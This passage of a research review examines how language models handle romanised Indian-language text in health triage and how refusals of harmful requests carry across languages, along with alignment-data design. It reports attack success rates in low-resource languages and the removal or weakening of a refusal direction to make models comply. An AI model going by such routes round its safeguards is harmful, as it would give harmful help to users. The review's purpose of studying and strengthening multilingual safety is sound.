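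Some spellings vary because Latin letters can represent the same sound in several ways. *Automatic Normalization of Word Variations in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2018) gives the example of *waqt* and *wakt* ("time"), and describes writers who drop most vowels. Other writers repeat or move vowels. *Sentiment Analysis of Code-Mixed Social Media Text (Hinglish)* (2021) lists *aaafat* and *afaat* as variants of *aafat* ("calamity").

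The variants multiply over a sentence. According to *Bollyrics* (2020), a paper on generating song lyrics, there are 64 ways to write *ye jaruri hai* ("it is necessary"), because writers choose between two options at each of six points (2⁶ = 64). Some spellings also match English words, such as Hindi *main* ("I").

People romanise mostly in chats and social media posts, so romanised text differs in topic and tone, as well as script, from the news and reference articles that make up much native-script text. Any of these differences could explain why a model does worse on romanised Hindi.

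### Common in messages, scarce in training text

Romanised messages made up 83% of the Hindi and 73% of the Telugu that the health service received. Public training corpora have nearly the opposite balance. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) counted 88 million tokens of romanised Hindi in its web corpus and 1,715 million in Devanagari, Hindi's native script, so about 5% of the Hindi was romanised. For Telugu, the counts were 39 million and 249 million, or about 14% romanised.

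Newer datasets have more romanised text, but software produces most of it. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a corpus with machine-transliterated romanised text in 12 languages. The corpus has about a tenth as much romanised text as native-script text in those languages. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) combines 1.66 million machine-romanised Hindi examples with about 15,000 written by users. Training on such data exposes a model to little of the spelling variation in real messages.

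OpenAI and Anthropic have not published comparable counts for their models, so the form ratio behind the results below is unknown.

### Sorting health messages by urgency

The health service answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies over WhatsApp. Khullar and colleagues sampled 3,153 messages in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Human annotators labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell, and eight language models then did the same.

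The researchers scored the models by weighted F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the model was correct when it used the label with what share of the label's cases it found. Weighted F1 averages these scores, giving more weight to more common labels. All eight models scored lowest on romanised messages. Compared with native script, scores fell by an average of 1 to 8 points for the leading models and by more for the small ones, and the drop in Nepali reached 24 points.

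The table gives the scores of two of the models.

| Language | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, romanised | Qwen3-80B, native | Qwen3-80B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |
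| All messages | 78.5 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 70.5 |

The last row understates the gap. GPT-4o lost only 2.6 points across all messages, less than in any single language, because Hindi, on which it did well in both scripts, makes up 40% of the romanised messages but only 15% of the native-script ones. When each language counts equally, the average loss is 5.8 points for GPT-4o and about 12 for Qwen3-80B.

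Most of the extra errors came from models calling clear messages vague. Four leading models labelled 25.2% of romanised non-emergencies vague, compared with 12.8% of those in native script. They recognised emergencies almost equally well in both scripts (65.4% against 66.8%).

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this organisation. They multiply the 41 million people it has reached by the romanised share of their sample (56%) and an average penalty of 8.6%. They treat a difference in F1 as an error rate and assume one message per person, so the estimate is only a rough guide to scale.

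### The same questions in both scripts

People who type in Latin letters might ask vaguer questions, so Khullar and colleagues tested models on the same questions in both scripts. They took 453 prompts that doctors had already sorted by urgency from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. GPT-4o translated each prompt into all six languages, once in native script and once in romanised form. Five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions.

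Differences in what people ask can't explain this drop, because every question appears in both scripts. Hasty typing is also an unlikely cause, since GPT-4o wrote the text. However, it may have written one version better than the other. If its romanised Kannada was inaccurate, translation errors caused some of the drop.

In a second test, GPT-4o converted the real romanised messages into native script before the models sorted them. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0, about the level of messages originally in native script. GPT-4o did both the conversion and its own sorting, so it could evidently read many of the messages it had mislabelled. Conversion also tidies the spelling, which may account for some of the gain.

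When GPT-4o was prompted to convert every romanised message and reason about it before choosing a label, the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. Using this prompt only for messages the model had first labelled vague raised the share to 69.3%.

Khullar and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, using GPT-5.1 to judge whether it had understood each message. In Hindi, 92% of the model's errors on romanised HealthBench prompts came after it had understood the prompt, compared with about 31% in Kannada and Telugu. They then kept only the prompts that the model had understood in both scripts. On these, it scored 74.8 in native script, almost the same as in English, and 70.9 in romanised text. The romanised score was 11.2 points lower than the native-script score in Kannada and 2.0 points lower in Hindi, but slightly higher in Punjabi.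 The judge accepted minor distortions as understanding, so subtle misreadings could account for some of the remaining loss.

Research on models' internals also finds partial separation between native and romanised text. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons and features that respond mainly to one language. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the sets they found for native and machine-romanised text usually had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3, and the romanised sets had almost no overlap with the English ones. Overlap stayed low in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate romanised text fairly well.

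Their method selects language-specific units and excludes those that respond to a meaning in any language, so it can't show how much of the content is shared. Their result also isn't comparable with the much higher overlap for Serbian, which covered all active features. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of transliteration research, cites experiments in which models encoded concepts identically in native and romanised script. Both results can be true if a model represents meaning in one place and script in another.

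### When models write romanised text

Many people who type in Latin letters also want replies in the same script. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) gave four models 142 English questions with their answers and asked the models to write both in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada.

The weaker models failed in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to other scripts in 24 of its 142 Telugu answers, sometimes for whole paragraphs. Qwen3.5-35B returned the English answer unchanged in 16 cases for Telugu and 19 for Kannada. In 13 cases, it repeated a word or phrase until it reached the length limit.

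The main automatic metric measures how close the output is in meaning to the English original, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. An unchanged English answer therefore scores 1.00, while Qwen's genuine romanised Telugu averaged 0.67. Answers with paragraphs in native script still scored 0.80 to 0.84 because the meaning was right. Since the metric is designed to score meaning regardless of form, it doesn't measure whether the model used the form the user asked for.

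Sharma and colleagues therefore scored such failures as zero, which lowered Gemini's Telugu average to 0.63. Excluding the failures would have given about 0.76, close to GPT-5.5's 0.79.

Tone is harder to check automatically. Native speakers found some of Gemini's answers too formal for a chat. They rated GPT-5.5 at 10.73 out of 12 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 9.30, although the two models' metric scores differed by only 0.004. On a common scale, the metric understates the gap about 30-fold. Sharma and colleagues report 357-fold because they divide points on a 12-point scale by points on a 0-to-1 scale. Even the 30-fold estimate is uncertain, because the ratings cover only 72 answers from all four models, with one rater per language, and the researchers deliberately included many likely failures.

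### Roman Urdu and hate speech

Romanisation seems to help in a study of Urdu, which people also often type in Latin letters. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in the original and then in the model's own English translation. The share of posts whose label changed ranged from 15.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 31.6% (Qwen2.5-7B). For every model, labels changed less often in the two romanised datasets, one in Roman Urdu and one mixing Roman Urdu with English, than in the native-script datasets. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Roman Urdu shares more words and tokens with English.

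The comparison has weak controls because the romanised and native-script posts came from different datasets. The mixed dataset was collected to study emotions, so it may contain few borderline cases of hate speech, and blatant abuse or plainly harmless posts would get the same label in any script.

Consistency is also different from accuracy, since a model that labelled every post normal would be perfectly consistent but miss every post that wasn't. Translation quality matters too. On 125 posts, three leading models changed 12% to 15% of labels with Google Translate and 19% to 25% with another translation system.

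Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the pattern "suggestive rather than conclusive". The HealthBench result is better evidence about the effect of script because it compares the same content in both forms, though the task is different. Repeating the Urdu test with each post in both scripts would show whether romanisation makes moderation more consistent.

### Training on transliterated text

Developers can convert all their training text to one script or add transliterated copies to the original. Both methods can turn words that related languages share into identical tokens, which gives the model more links between the languages. Jayakumar and colleagues describe an older multilingual model that did much better on Uyghur when it was written in Latin letters, which exposed the language's similarity to Turkish.

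Transliteration can also hide words that languages share. The same model got worse at Mingrelian when researchers converted it to Latin letters, because this hid its overlap with Georgian, a related language that the model had already learned in Georgian script. Unrelated languages share few words for transliteration to expose, and Gaber and colleagues found no transfer of facts between English and Arabic when they spelled the Arabic in Latin letters.

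Romanisation can lose information because several native spellings can become the same Latin string. Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, measured this by training models with 149 million parameters on the same documents in native script and in romanised form. The average score over five language-understanding tasks was 81.0 for Hindi in native script and 80.7 in basic Latin letters. Scores for Arabic and Russian also barely fell. The Chinese score fell from 78.4 to 74.1 because many Chinese characters have the same pronunciation. With a converter that adds accent marks, it fell to 76.3. Merging *now* and *Now* in an English vocabulary causes the same kind of loss.

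When Ebing and colleagues trained one model on six languages, they found no evidence that the extra shared tokens caused interference between them.

Closer alignment between languages doesn't always improve results on tasks. Jayakumar and colleagues describe a study in which adding transliterated text raised the similarity of unrelated sentences as much as that of translated ones. The model had moved all its representations closer together without getting better at matching meanings. Adding a contrastive objective, as Howe and Wingate did for their clones, corrected this. Performance in languages without task training still didn't improve consistently, possibly because the objective aligns whole sentences, while tasks such as finding names depend on individual words.

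Most of this research used models that classify or translate text. Jayakumar and colleagues found little work on models that predict the next token, as today's chatbots do.

For messaging, the training text would also need realistic spelling. *Sequence to Sequence Networks for Roman-Urdu to Urdu Transliteration* (2017) collected 100 spellings for each of 5,000 common Urdu words, such as *rha*, *raha* and *rahaa*, and used each spelling as often as people did. Schäfer and colleagues' experiment with duplicate tokens suggests that a model could easily learn the common variants because they appear in the same contexts, though rare variants would remain a problem.

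### Rarity, spelling, tokenisation or topic

The HealthBench test makes it unlikely that topic explains the whole gap. Longer token sequences probably don't explain it either. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares token counts for the same text in both scripts. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, romanised text took 1.08 times as many tokens as native script in Hindi and 0.90 times as many in Telugu. With Qwen2.5's, it took 0.43 times as many in Hindi and 0.29 times as many in Telugu. Yet GPT-4o's score dropped more in Telugu than in Hindi, and Qwen2.5-7B also did worse on romanised messages.

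A short token sequence can still represent text poorly if its tokens are fragments of English words. Arimbur and colleagues also used carefully romanised Wikipedia text, whereas chat spellings may split into more tokens.

Ebing and colleagues' Hindi models learned equally well from either script, so Latin letters themselves don't seem to be the problem. Lack of practice with romanised text matters more, at least in Chinese. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, reports that romanising Chinese test questions cut accuracy by an average of 60% in relative terms. Ebing and colleagues' model, which had trained on romanised Chinese, scored only about 5% lower than its native-script counterpart. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the difference between their results is too large to be explained only by the information that romanisation loses.

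That leaves the rarity of romanised text and its irregular spelling as possible explanations. These data can't separate the two because romanised text is both rarer and less regularly spelled. In the 2019 web corpus, romanised text made up a larger share of the Telugu text than of the Hindi, but there was less of it in total. If newer corpora are similar, GPT-4o's larger drop in Telugu suggests that the amount of romanised text matters more than its share, though two languages are weak evidence.

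The average penalty was 8.6% on real messages and 5.4 points on the tidier HealthBench text, but spelling may not explain the difference, because the two tests used different questions and labels. To measure directly how much irregular spelling lowers a trained model's performance, researchers could romanise the same native-script messages twice, once with a fixed spelling for each word and once with spellings drawn from real chats, and compare the results. To measure the effect of rarity, they would need to train several models on different amounts of romanised text.

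## Whether refusals carry across languages and scripts

In the health-triage tests, models misjudged many romanised messages that they had understood. Refusals can fail in the same way. To handle a harmful request safely, a model has to understand the request, recognise the harm, and respond accordingly. If a model refuses a request in English but not in Tajik, any of these steps could have failed in Tajik, so the missing refusal alone doesn't show that the model learned separate values for the two languages.

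### Refusal rates in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages. They gave the requests to three open models, translated the answers back into English, and used an automatic classifier to identify refusals. The table gives the percentage of requests each model did not refuse in nine of the languages.

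| Language | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Gemma 2 (9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Script alone doesn't explain these differences. Yoruba uses Latin letters and has by far the worst results, while Russian, which is written in Cyrillic, has rates close to those for English.

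Wang and colleagues count every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, even confused or useless ones, so the true rate of harmful help is lower than these figures. The gap may be largest in languages that a model handles badly.

### A shared refusal direction

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each language by subtracting the average representation of harmless requests from the average representation of harmful ones. These directions were nearly parallel across well-covered languages.

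Parallel directions could belong to separate mechanisms with similar geometry, so the researchers also tested whether the English direction affects behaviour in other languages. Strengthening it brought non-refusals close to zero in most languages, and weakening it made refusals much rarer in all of them. Directions from German and Thai had similar effects. These results are causal evidence that the languages share a refusal mechanism. Yoruba was again an exception, as strengthening the English direction in Gemma lowered its non-refusals only from 58% to 28%.

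To explain why models still fail outside English, Wang and colleagues measured how clearly harmful and harmless requests form separate groups. For each request, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its own group and *b* its average distance from the other group. The silhouette score is the average of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. In Llama, it was 0.50 for English but only 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for Thai. Requests that got past the model lay between the two groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation is a key reason for the missing refusals.

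The Yoruba results don't fit this explanation well. Llama's silhouette score for Yoruba was 0.32, higher than for German, yet the model refused almost all the German requests and few of the Yoruba ones.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested the same three models on the same requests in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with more than 1% of the pages, 78.9% in those with 0.1% to 1%, and 43.9% in those with less than 0.1%.

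They then scored each request by how far its representation extends along a direction computed from the ten best-covered languages. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. The models' representations therefore distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even in languages where the models seldom refused.

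However, harmful requests scored lower in the rarest languages. As an invented example, suppose harmful requests score 8 to 10 in English and 3 to 5 in Amharic, harmless ones score 0 to 2 in both, and the model refuses any request that scores above 6. The score separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly in both languages, but the model refuses the harmful ones only in English. A smaller gap like this between the two groups may also explain why Wang and colleagues found weaker separation.

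Aziz and colleagues tested a correction that strengthened the direction only for requests that a small classifier judged harmful. When they set the classifier's threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%.

In 94% of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier had missed the harmful request. In 68% of Qwen's, the classifier had flagged the request, but the model still didn't refuse after the correction. Amharic was an extreme case, with the classifier flagging 84% of the harmful requests and Qwen refusing only 32%.

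*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also supports the view that models recognize a harmful request and refuse it in separate steps. It reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the directions for harmfulness and refusal in OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS.

The harmful requests came from safety tests and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two sets differ in subject as well as intent. This weakens the evidence for recognition, because a high score could partly reflect a topic such as weapons or hacking. A stricter test would use harmless requests on the same topics.

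A refusal isn't proof of recognition either. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, but also 39.8% of harmless ones.

### Bashkir, Tajik and Persian

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the tests of Wang and colleagues on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and added three languages written in Cyrillic. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. By a separate measure, 16% of the Belarusian requests were successful attacks, about two thirds of those the model failed to refuse.

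Strengthening the English refusal direction reduced non-refusals to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. This corrected nearly all the failures in Belarusian and about half in the other two, much like the result for Yoruba in Gemma. These figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't measure whether the model also started refusing harmless ones.

Only the Belarusian direction was parallel to the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer Ivanova used for the comparison, but lined up better with it in later layers. The Tajik direction lined up better in earlier layers.

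Ivanova concludes that directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusals in any language, but the published rates for Tajik are less clear-cut. Weakening the Tajik direction raised non-refusals from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, so Tajik seems to have some connection to the shared mechanism. The model refused only 8% of harmful Tajik requests, which left few refusals for computing a direction. A weak result may therefore reflect a poor estimate as well as a separate mechanism.

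Tajik and Persian are closely related, and their speakers can largely understand each other, but Persian uses Arabic script. Aziz and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model refused 67.0% of the same requests in Persian, leaving 33.0% unrefused, compared with 92.0% unrefused for Tajik in the larger model.

The two studies used different models and automatic judges. For Yoruba, the same 7-billion-parameter model had a non-refusal rate of 56.5% according to Aziz and colleagues and 74.0% according to Wang and colleagues, whose method Ivanova followed. Adding this 17.5-point difference to the Persian rate would raise it to about 50%, still far below the Tajik rate. Under Wang and colleagues' method, the larger model had lower non-refusal rates in English and Yoruba than the smaller one, so the difference in model size probably makes the gap between Persian and Tajik look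 smaller than it is.

The gap is striking for two such similar languages, but it can't be attributed to script alone. Tajik also has far less web text and more Russian loanwords. The Tajik translations may be worse too, because Ivanova checked them using a background in Persian rather than native knowledge of Tajik.

Belarusian shares its script and many words with Russian, a language in which models refuse reliably. Tajik shares words with Persian but writes them in different letters. Belarusian may therefore benefit from anchors that Tajik lacks. But Belarusian also has more language resources than Tajik, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of anchors.

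### Answers that only look safe or unsafe

If a model can't parse a request, it may produce incoherent or off-topic text instead of a refusal or harmful help. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, with a native speaker checking the Somali. Refusal rates were 40 to 93 percentage points lower in Somali. For three of the models, most of the Somali answers that weren't refusals were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Bin Safi (2026) found a similar pattern in *Recoverable but Unused*. Ten open models refused fewer requests when the requests were respelled, and most of the lost refusals were replaced by off-topic text rather than harmful help.

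Counting only harmful answers makes a model look safe when it doesn't understand a request. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested comprehension separately by asking models to summarise each request's goal in English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

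In the main test, the models could open a web page before answering a harmful request. When the small models opened a page, 64.3% of their answers were harmful in English, compared with 52.7% in the four rarer languages. Refusals stayed at about a quarter of the answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. When copyright requests were excluded, the share of harmful answers fell only for requests the models had not understood. For requests they had understood, it was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the rarer languages.

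Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, show a similar pattern in Persian. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested two models and found both less safe overall in Persian than in English. However, malicious instructions hidden in a harmless task worked less often in Persian. The evaluators suspected the models were worse at following Persian instructions, because many tool calls failed and the models often left harmful tasks unfinished. They expect safety in Persian to decline as the models get better at the language.

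Ordinary answers in Persian were more reassuring. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that they generally followed safety guidelines. But the models often avoided the safety issue by answering a less harmful question, so some of these answers may reflect a misreading of the prompt rather than deliberate caution.

### Larger and newer models

Nawal and colleagues also tested four commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. These models understood the rarer languages much better than the small models did, but they were less safe outside English. They opened a page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 70.9% in the four rarer languages. Among those requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the rarer languages and 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi.

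The four models opened the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. They opened it for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so a general tendency to open more pages in Igbo can't explain the increase. The rates for harmful requests are probably high partly because every page in the test directly supported the harmful goal.

These commercial models are no longer current. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on the newer Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 97.84% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless overall. It describes the differences between the seven tested languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian) as minimal.

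The result suggests that the gaps seen in smaller models, such as Llama's in Korean, aren't inevitable. But all seven languages are common online, so we can't assume the result holds for Tajik, Bashkir or Yoruba. The test also used single requests, so it was easier than Nawal and colleagues' web-page test.

### Shared mechanism, unequal access

The evidence fits a shared refusal mechanism that some languages activate more strongly than others. A direction computed from English changes refusals in languages with other scripts, and harmful requests remain distinguishable in many languages where models rarely refuse. Strengthening the English direction corrected about half of the failures in Tajik, where it should have little effect if each language had its own mechanism.

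That correction is stronger evidence that languages share a final refusal step than that they share an understanding of harm, because strengthening the direction may push a model towards refusing whether or not it has understood the request. The model could still learn to recognise harm partly separately in each language. The failures that remained in Qwen after correction also suggest that weak recognition isn't the only problem.

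Refusals are rarest in the languages with the least web text, but this doesn't establish that unbalanced training data causes the unequal access. Common Crawl is only a stand-in for the models' unpublished training data, and its tiers predict refusals imperfectly. Llama refused 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a top-tier language, but 75.2% in Greek, a middle-tier one. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% and Qwen 22.9%, so differences between models can be as large as differences between tiers.

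Languages with little web text also tend to have less safety training data, poorer translations and words that split into more tokens. Any of these could reduce refusals. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the form ratio from that of the amount of text. These researchers all tested finished models without varying the training data, so their results can't show whether the imbalance that matters is in the general training text or in the safety training.

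Serbian would allow a cleaner comparison because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin scripts. Researchers could write the same harmful and harmless requests in each script, then separately measure how often a model understands them, recognizes the harmful ones and refuses. Comparing models trained on different mixtures of the scripts would show whether data balance causes any remaining gap.

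## Choosing training data so that aligned behaviour carries across forms

Developers make two decisions about data that affect whether refusals carry across forms. They choose the mix of forms in pretraining, the long initial training on ordinary text, and this mix influences how far the model unifies the forms. They also choose whether to write the alignment examples, a much smaller set that usually follows pretraining, in one form or several.

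How many forms the alignment examples need depends on how far pretraining has unified them. In a simplified model, a request's refusal score is the dot product of a weight vector *w* and the request's representation *h*. A training step on a harmful request in form A adds ηh_A to *w*, where η is a small positive number. This raises the scores of the request in form A and of the same request in form B by

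$$\Delta s_A=\eta\,\lVert h_A\rVert^2,\qquad \Delta s_B=\eta\,h_A\cdot h_B$$

If the two vectors have the same length, the second increase divided by the first is their cosine similarity. Training in form A carries over completely when the cosine is 1 and not at all when it is 0. Real training changes many layers at once, but the duplicate-token experiment fits a cosine of 1, since learning carried over fully from one copy of each token to the other.

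The same step also raises the refusal score of any harmless request with a similar representation. Suppose h_A has a cosine of 0.8 with the harmful request in form B and 0.6 with a harmless one in form B. A step that adds 10 points to the harmful request's refusal score in form A also adds 8 points to its score in form B and 6 to the harmless request's score. Alignment data therefore also needs harmless examples, to bring the harmless request's score back down.

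### English training and toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach ran an early test in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024). They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The training data were 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, though they trained less than 2% of the Llama model's parameters.

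They traced the effect to neurons shared across languages. Using English text, they found 36 neurons in mGPT, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words. These neurons also responded to toxic prompts in other languages. Suppressing them by hand lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Toxicity fell most in languages whose sentences the model matched well with their English translations (a correlation of 0.73). Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, but they also had the least pretraining text of the 17 languages, so the correlation doesn't separate the effect of unification from that of the amount of text.

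Training a model to avoid toxic words may transfer more easily than training it to refuse harmful requests, which can be politely worded. Li, Yong and Bach cite several earlier studies in which refusal training transferred poorly.

### Varying the languages of refusal training

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used DPO to train two Llama models to prefer refusals to harmful answers. Other developers had already removed the refusal direction from both models. The training data had 2,889 examples in each of 12 European languages. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, averaged over the 12 languages.

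| Training data | Examples | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Training in all 12 languages worked best for the larger model. English-only training left clear gaps. In Slovenian, for example, the attack success rate was 19.8%, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the 12-language mixture was also best for the smaller model, but it ranked last of the four mixtures by their averages.

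English-only training was less successful in the smaller model than it looks, because the model became less likely to reply in the language of the question. The share of replies that did so dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English is safe, but it may be useless to someone who doesn't read English.

The experiment doesn't isolate balance either, because the 12-language set had 12 times as many examples as the English one. The sets with and without English are closer in size, but their results are hard to interpret. In the larger model, attack success in Polish rose from 0.55% to 8.25% when English was left out, although both sets had the same number of Polish examples. Either the English examples did a lot to protect against attacks in Polish, or results vary a lot between runs.

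The single-language runs on the smaller model all used the same number of examples. Averaged over the 12 test languages, attack success was 2.5% after training in English, 5.8% after German and 20.8% after Latvian. English training even worked better on Latvian requests (6.2% attack success) than Latvian training did (8.1%), while 35% of attacks in English still succeeded after Latvian training. Training therefore transferred much better from a well-covered language to a rare one than the reverse. Differences in example quality may explain some of this, since language models generated all the examples.

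Both models had also learned to refuse before other developers removed the refusal direction, so the new training may have restored an old behaviour. That could take fewer examples than teaching a new one.

### Training in 44 languages and testing in 16 others

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, produced examples in many more languages. They replaced the dangerous phrases in English requests with blanks, translated the templates, and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless phrases. This gave them similarly worded requests, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. They fine-tuned models on these examples mixed with ordinary instructions, then applied DPO. The table shows attack success rates before and after both stages.

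| Model | 43 trained languages (without English) | 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |

The held-out languages improved almost as much as the trained ones, but many of them have close relatives in the training set, such as Croatian and Serbian for Bosnian. Hausa and Zulu have only distant relatives there, and in Apertus their rates fell much less, from 11.1% to 6.9% for Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% for Zulu. In Yoruba, an African language with training examples, the rate fell from 26.7% to 1.2%.

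Direct examples did not always help. In Olmo, attack success in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, although Amharic was a training language. The starting rate may have been low because the model's answers were too confused to be harmful.

Neuwinger and colleagues also trained the base version of Apertus, which had received no alignment training from its developers. After this training, its attack success rate across languages was 1.5%, compared with 1.4% for the version its developers had already aligned. In this case, the training therefore did more than restore an earlier behaviour.

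Transfer to held-out languages makes sense if refusals in different languages use some of the same components. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for chains of connected neurons that contribute to refusals in English and nine other languages. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they took the chains that the other languages shared with English and replaced their activity with its average on harmless text. This raised the attack success rate in the other languages from 32.5% to 91.7%. Doing the same to an equal number of random chains barely changed the rate, leaving it at 32.3%.

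All these experiments add the alignment examples after pretraining, so they do not show whether the examples would carry over better across forms if developers mixed them into the pretraining text, while the model was still forming its representations.

### When the form predicts the refusal

Suppose developers have 20,000 alignment examples, half refusals and half ordinary answers. The table shows four ways to divide them between two forms, with the mutual information between form and behaviour in the last column.

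| Design | Form A: refusals / ordinary | Form B: refusals / ordinary | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 10,000 / 0 | 0 / 10,000 | 1 |
| Refusals in A only | 10,000 / 5,000 | 0 / 5,000 | 0.31 |
| Crossed | 5,000 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 0 |
| Crossed, with B rare | 9,000 / 9,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0 |

In the separated design, a model can fit every example by refusing every request in form A and answering every request in form B. It would then refuse harmless requests in form A and comply with harmful ones in form B. The crossed design removes form as a cue for refusal without adding examples.

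The separated and crossed designs both have 10,000 examples in each form, so counting examples per form would not reveal the problem. Equal counts aren't necessary either. In the last row, form B has a tenth of the examples, but half the examples in each form are refusals, so the form still doesn't predict the behaviour. Equal counts are also a poor target for pretraining, because the two forms can be balanced overall even when each topic appears in only one of them.

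Developers can cross the data by randomly assigning each request to a form. Translating every request into both forms would also work, but 20,000 examples would then cover only 10,000 different requests.

Crossing removes one shortcut, but the model could still learn a separate refusal mechanism for each form instead of unifying the two. Other features of a request can also predict refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues noticed that short, one-sentence tasks in their safety data almost always had refusals as responses, so they added 25,103 short harmless requests with ordinary answers.

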